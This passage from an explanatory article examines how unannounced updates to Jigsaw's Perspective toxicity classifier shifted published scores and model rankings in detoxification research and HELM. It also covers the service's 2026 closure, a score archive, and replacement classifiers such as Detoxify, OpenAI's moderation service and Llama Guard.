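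Some of the largest changes were clearly corrections. The older version scored "Are you developing an IoT product" at 0.78 and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84, while the newer one scored them at 0.02 and 0.11. Most of the prompts whose scores rose the most contained swear words that the older version had missed, often inside longer words. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show that most of the 10,000 changes were improvements.

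Scores for individual attributes also changed, and threat scores changed the most. Pozzobon and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for threat, 0.097 for overall toxicity and 0.093 for profanity. An update could therefore change which attribute scores highest in a draft, which would change the instruction that a corrector receives.

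Many researchers score their continuations with the current version of Perspective but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this a mistake because it mixes two versions of the classifier. Suppose the old version labeled 200 prompts toxic and the new one labels only 100 of them toxic. If a model produces toxic text on 80 of those 100 prompts and on 40 of the others, its toxicity probability on toxic prompts is 60% with the old labels and 80% with the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found a shift in the same direction when they rescored the five base models from the original study. Two methods tested on the same prompts can still be compared, but the old labels make both look less toxic than new labels would.

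### Changed rankings in HELM

The updates also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ran many language models through the same tests. When HELM's maintainers added a model, they used Perspective to score five of its continuations per prompt, and they did not update the scores later. Models added months apart could therefore have scores from different versions of Perspective.

When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. For example, the toxic fraction of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101, but the model fell from 31st to 34th because others moved past it.

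The largest change was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, whose toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, taking it from 35th place to 23rd. A drop of 1.7 percentage points moved it twelve places because the models were so close together, and ranks in this part of the table meant little even before Perspective changed. After rescoring, the models in 17th to 34th place all had toxic fractions between 0.083 and 0.101.

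The least toxic models mostly kept their positions. Many came from Cohere, where the researchers worked, but these models had also done well before the rescoring.

HELM's figures are also hard to compare with those from other studies. HELM counts identical continuations only once but still divides by five, so a model that wrote the same insult five times would have a toxic fraction of 0.2 for that prompt instead of 1. It also uses Perspective's score for one passage of the continuation, while most studies use the score for the whole text. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM's maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations, so they are unlikely to rescore the whole benchmark before Perspective closes.

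### How an old figure can create an improvement

The UDDIA method adjusts a language model's word probabilities during generation to reduce both toxicity and bias. Its published expected maximum toxicity was 33.2%, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months after publication, it was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change.

If another team had copied UDDIA exactly, scored its output in 2023 and compared the result with the published figure, they would have reported a 29% reduction in toxicity even though the two methods were identical.

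Let M₁ be a result from the old version of the classifier and M₂ a result from the new one. The comparison with a published figure is then

M₂(new method) − M₁(old method) = [M₂(new method) − M₂(old method)] + [M₂(old method) − M₁(old method)]

Only M₂(new method) − M₂(old method) compares the methods. The rest of the difference in scores comes from the change in the classifier, measured on the old method's text. For the copy of UDDIA, the difference between the methods is zero, and the change in the classifier accounts for the full −9.6 percentage points.

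Mixing old and new scores can reverse a ranking. DExperts, which steers a model with an expert and an anti-expert, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 31.4%, slightly better than UDDIA's 33.2%. DExperts looks much worse if that 31.4% is compared with UDDIA's 2023 score of 23.6%. But when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both methods, DExperts was still less toxic.

Researchers can't correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount, because the updates affected some methods more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues scaled the six methods' scores from 0 (least toxic) to 1 (most toxic). After rescoring, UDDIA rose by 0.11 on this scale, and DAPT, which is further training on non-toxic text, fell by 0.15. UDDIA's original paper had copied the scores of competing methods from the 2021 DExperts study, which probably made UDDIA look better than it was.

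The same problem affects the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.025 lower than Quark's, but Quark's own score fell by about twice that much when other researchers retested it in 2023. We therefore can't tell from the published scores which method was better.

### When a comparison is sound

A comparison of two methods is sound if the same classifier version scored both sets of continuations and the researchers generated both sets from the same prompts, with the same number of samples, length limit and sampling settings. The methods should also start from the same language model, unless the aim is to compare complete systems.

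Perspective doesn't report which version produced a score. Without that information, researchers can best score both sets of texts they are comparing at about the same time, and score a fixed set of control texts before and after. If the control scores stay the same, the model probably didn't change in between. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend control texts for benchmarks that keep adding models. They also ask researchers to publish their continuations, the scores and the date of scoring.

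If the old continuations are unavailable, researchers should assume that the published scores are out of date and rerun the old method. For methods based on GPT-2, this takes little computing power by current standards. Comparisons within a single paper are usually safe if the same researchers ran and scored every method. Wu and colleagues' test of sentence-level rewards against whole-text rewards is one example.

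Results can be rescored only if somebody kept the continuations, so Pozzobon and colleagues could study only methods whose continuations were public or whose authors supplied them.

### The end of the service

According to its closure notice, Jigsaw will run Perspective through 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate. It stopped accepting requests for access and for higher usage limits after February 2026. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

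Researchers who already have access can still rescore a standard experiment, which has 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, or 250,000 texts. Cohere For AI's *black-box-api-challenges* (2023), the code for the rescoring study, limits requests to one per second by default. At that rate, rescoring the experiment takes about three days. Rescoring 25 continuations for every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts would take almost 29 days, so researchers would have to start by the beginning of December to finish before Perspective closes.

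Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion and 18 were critiques of it. Others used it to filter training data or evaluate language models. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the researchers could not obtain the full text of 57 papers they wanted to check, and they found 12 of the 241 only by tracing where data sets had come from.

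Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Researchers were still using it shortly before the closure. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (September 2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games, used Perspective alongside OpenAI's moderation service and several language models. Running old and new classifiers on the same texts shows how far they agree, but researchers won't be able to do this with Perspective on new texts after the closure.

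### What the archive preserves

Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query. Every scored text has an overall toxicity score and scores for five attributes. Perspective could not score about 4% of the texts, mostly because it doesn't support their language.

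The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original data sets. This respects the data sets' licences and avoids spreading abusive posts further. But if the original publisher removes a text, its score in the archive becomes much less useful.

Researchers can use the archive to check whether an old score still held in 2026. The rescoring study's data are also public, so RealToxicityPrompts now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026, and researchers could check whether the large fall before 2023 continued. Hartmann and colleagues suggest measuring such changes but have not yet done so.

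Researchers can't use the archive to score a new continuation, or to find the score Perspective would have given a text in 2022 if nobody recorded it then. Its list of data sets includes output from some detoxification methods, such as PPLM, but has no entry for Quark, DExperts or the corrector of Welleck and colleagues. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* partly fills this gap with 2023 scores for DExperts and UDDIA.

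Researchers can also use the archive to adjust a replacement classifier, for example by choosing a threshold at which it flags as many texts as Perspective did. The two classifiers may still flag different texts. Suppose each flags 100 of 1,000 continuations, and 60 are flagged by both. A corrector trained against Perspective might revise all 100 that Perspective flagged, so that neither classifier flags them, and leave the rest unchanged. Perspective would then flag none, while the replacement would still flag 40. Even a well-matched replacement can therefore give a different estimate of how much a method helped.

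### What the replacements measure

The main alternatives differ in what they count as harmful and in how much control researchers have over them.

| Replacement | What it measures | Can researchers fix the version? | Who sets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | toxicity, as labelled in Jigsaw's public data | yes, by keeping a copy | Jigsaw, through the labels |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 categories of harm | partly, because OpenAI runs the model | OpenAI |
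| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | whether a text breaks a written policy | yes, by keeping the model and the policy | whoever writes the policy |
| Language model judges | whatever the instructions ask for | yes for downloadable models, only partly for hosted ones | whoever writes the instructions |

Detoxify is closest to Perspective because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. It is a sensible choice for continuing an older line of research, but it probably shares many of Perspective's errors. Its developers warn in the documentation that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

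OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, but none is called toxicity. *OpenAI Moderation*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, lists them, including harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and illicit activity. Harassment is probably the closest to an insult, but it might not cover a swear word aimed at nobody. The service would also flag things that Perspective was not built to detect, such as polite instructions for a crime. Adding up the scores for all the categories would therefore not reproduce a toxicity score.

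Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service's "omni-moderation-latest" name. That is a fair criticism of studies that use this name, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Recording the dated name would make results easier to interpret. The service is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI could also withdraw it.

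Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models trained to check text against a policy. Researchers can download them and write the policy themselves, so a study of insults doesn't have to adopt a company's definition of toxicity. As with other language model judges, results are comparable only if the studies use the same instructions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people rarely track versions of these policies. This is easier to solve than Perspective's hidden updates, because a paper can print the full policy.

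General language models can do the same job as Perspective, and in small tests some were much better at detecting implied hostility. OpenAI has released a downloadable model for this purpose. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle or changing kinds of harm and for cases where speed matters less than good explanations. Speed matters for RealToxicityPrompts, because a judge that wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about each of 250,000 continuations would generate 75 million tokens to evaluate one method.

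A judge that answers only yes or no also can't calculate expected maximum toxicity, which requires a score for each text. It can measure the toxic fraction and the toxicity probability, but even an accurate judge can distort the toxicity probability. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless statements in the ToxiGen test. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on ordinary continuations, it would wrongly flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations for 1 − 0.989²⁵, or about 24%, of prompts. The corrector's published toxicity probability was 2.6%. For models that rarely produce toxic text, researchers should report the toxic fraction and have people check the flagged texts.

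Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, alone or with downloadable classifiers, and using the archive only for comparison with old results. They assessed the replacements from published information without testing them, so it is still unclear which one best matches human judgments of detoxified models' output.

### Successors to Perspective

As of early December 2026, Perspective appears to have no official successor, and its models don't appear to have been released publicly. Jigsaw's notice mentions other tools inspired by Perspective but doesn't name them.

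New moderation models continue to appear. ROOST (2026), an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, explains in its roadmap that it helps people use detection models released by others rather than building new ones. In May 2026 it added CoPE-B-A4B, a classifier from the company Zentropi that applies a policy written by the user and is meant to be fast and cheap enough for busy platforms. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* lists later additions, including Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral. These models may be useful for measuring toxicity, but none can reproduce Perspective's old scores.

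Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and its instructions to labellers, or to hand the project to another organisation. Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, made a similar move in 2022, from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons. They also want a permanent working group, backed by several academic associations, to maintain shared classifiers. Funding is a serious obstacle, because research grants usually last a few years and a toxicity classifier needs regular updates as language changes.

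Releasing even the final version of Perspective would be more useful than the archive alone, because researchers could then score old and new continuations with the same model. If Jigsaw also kept and released earlier versions, researchers could measure how much of the progress reported since 2020 came from changes in the classifier.
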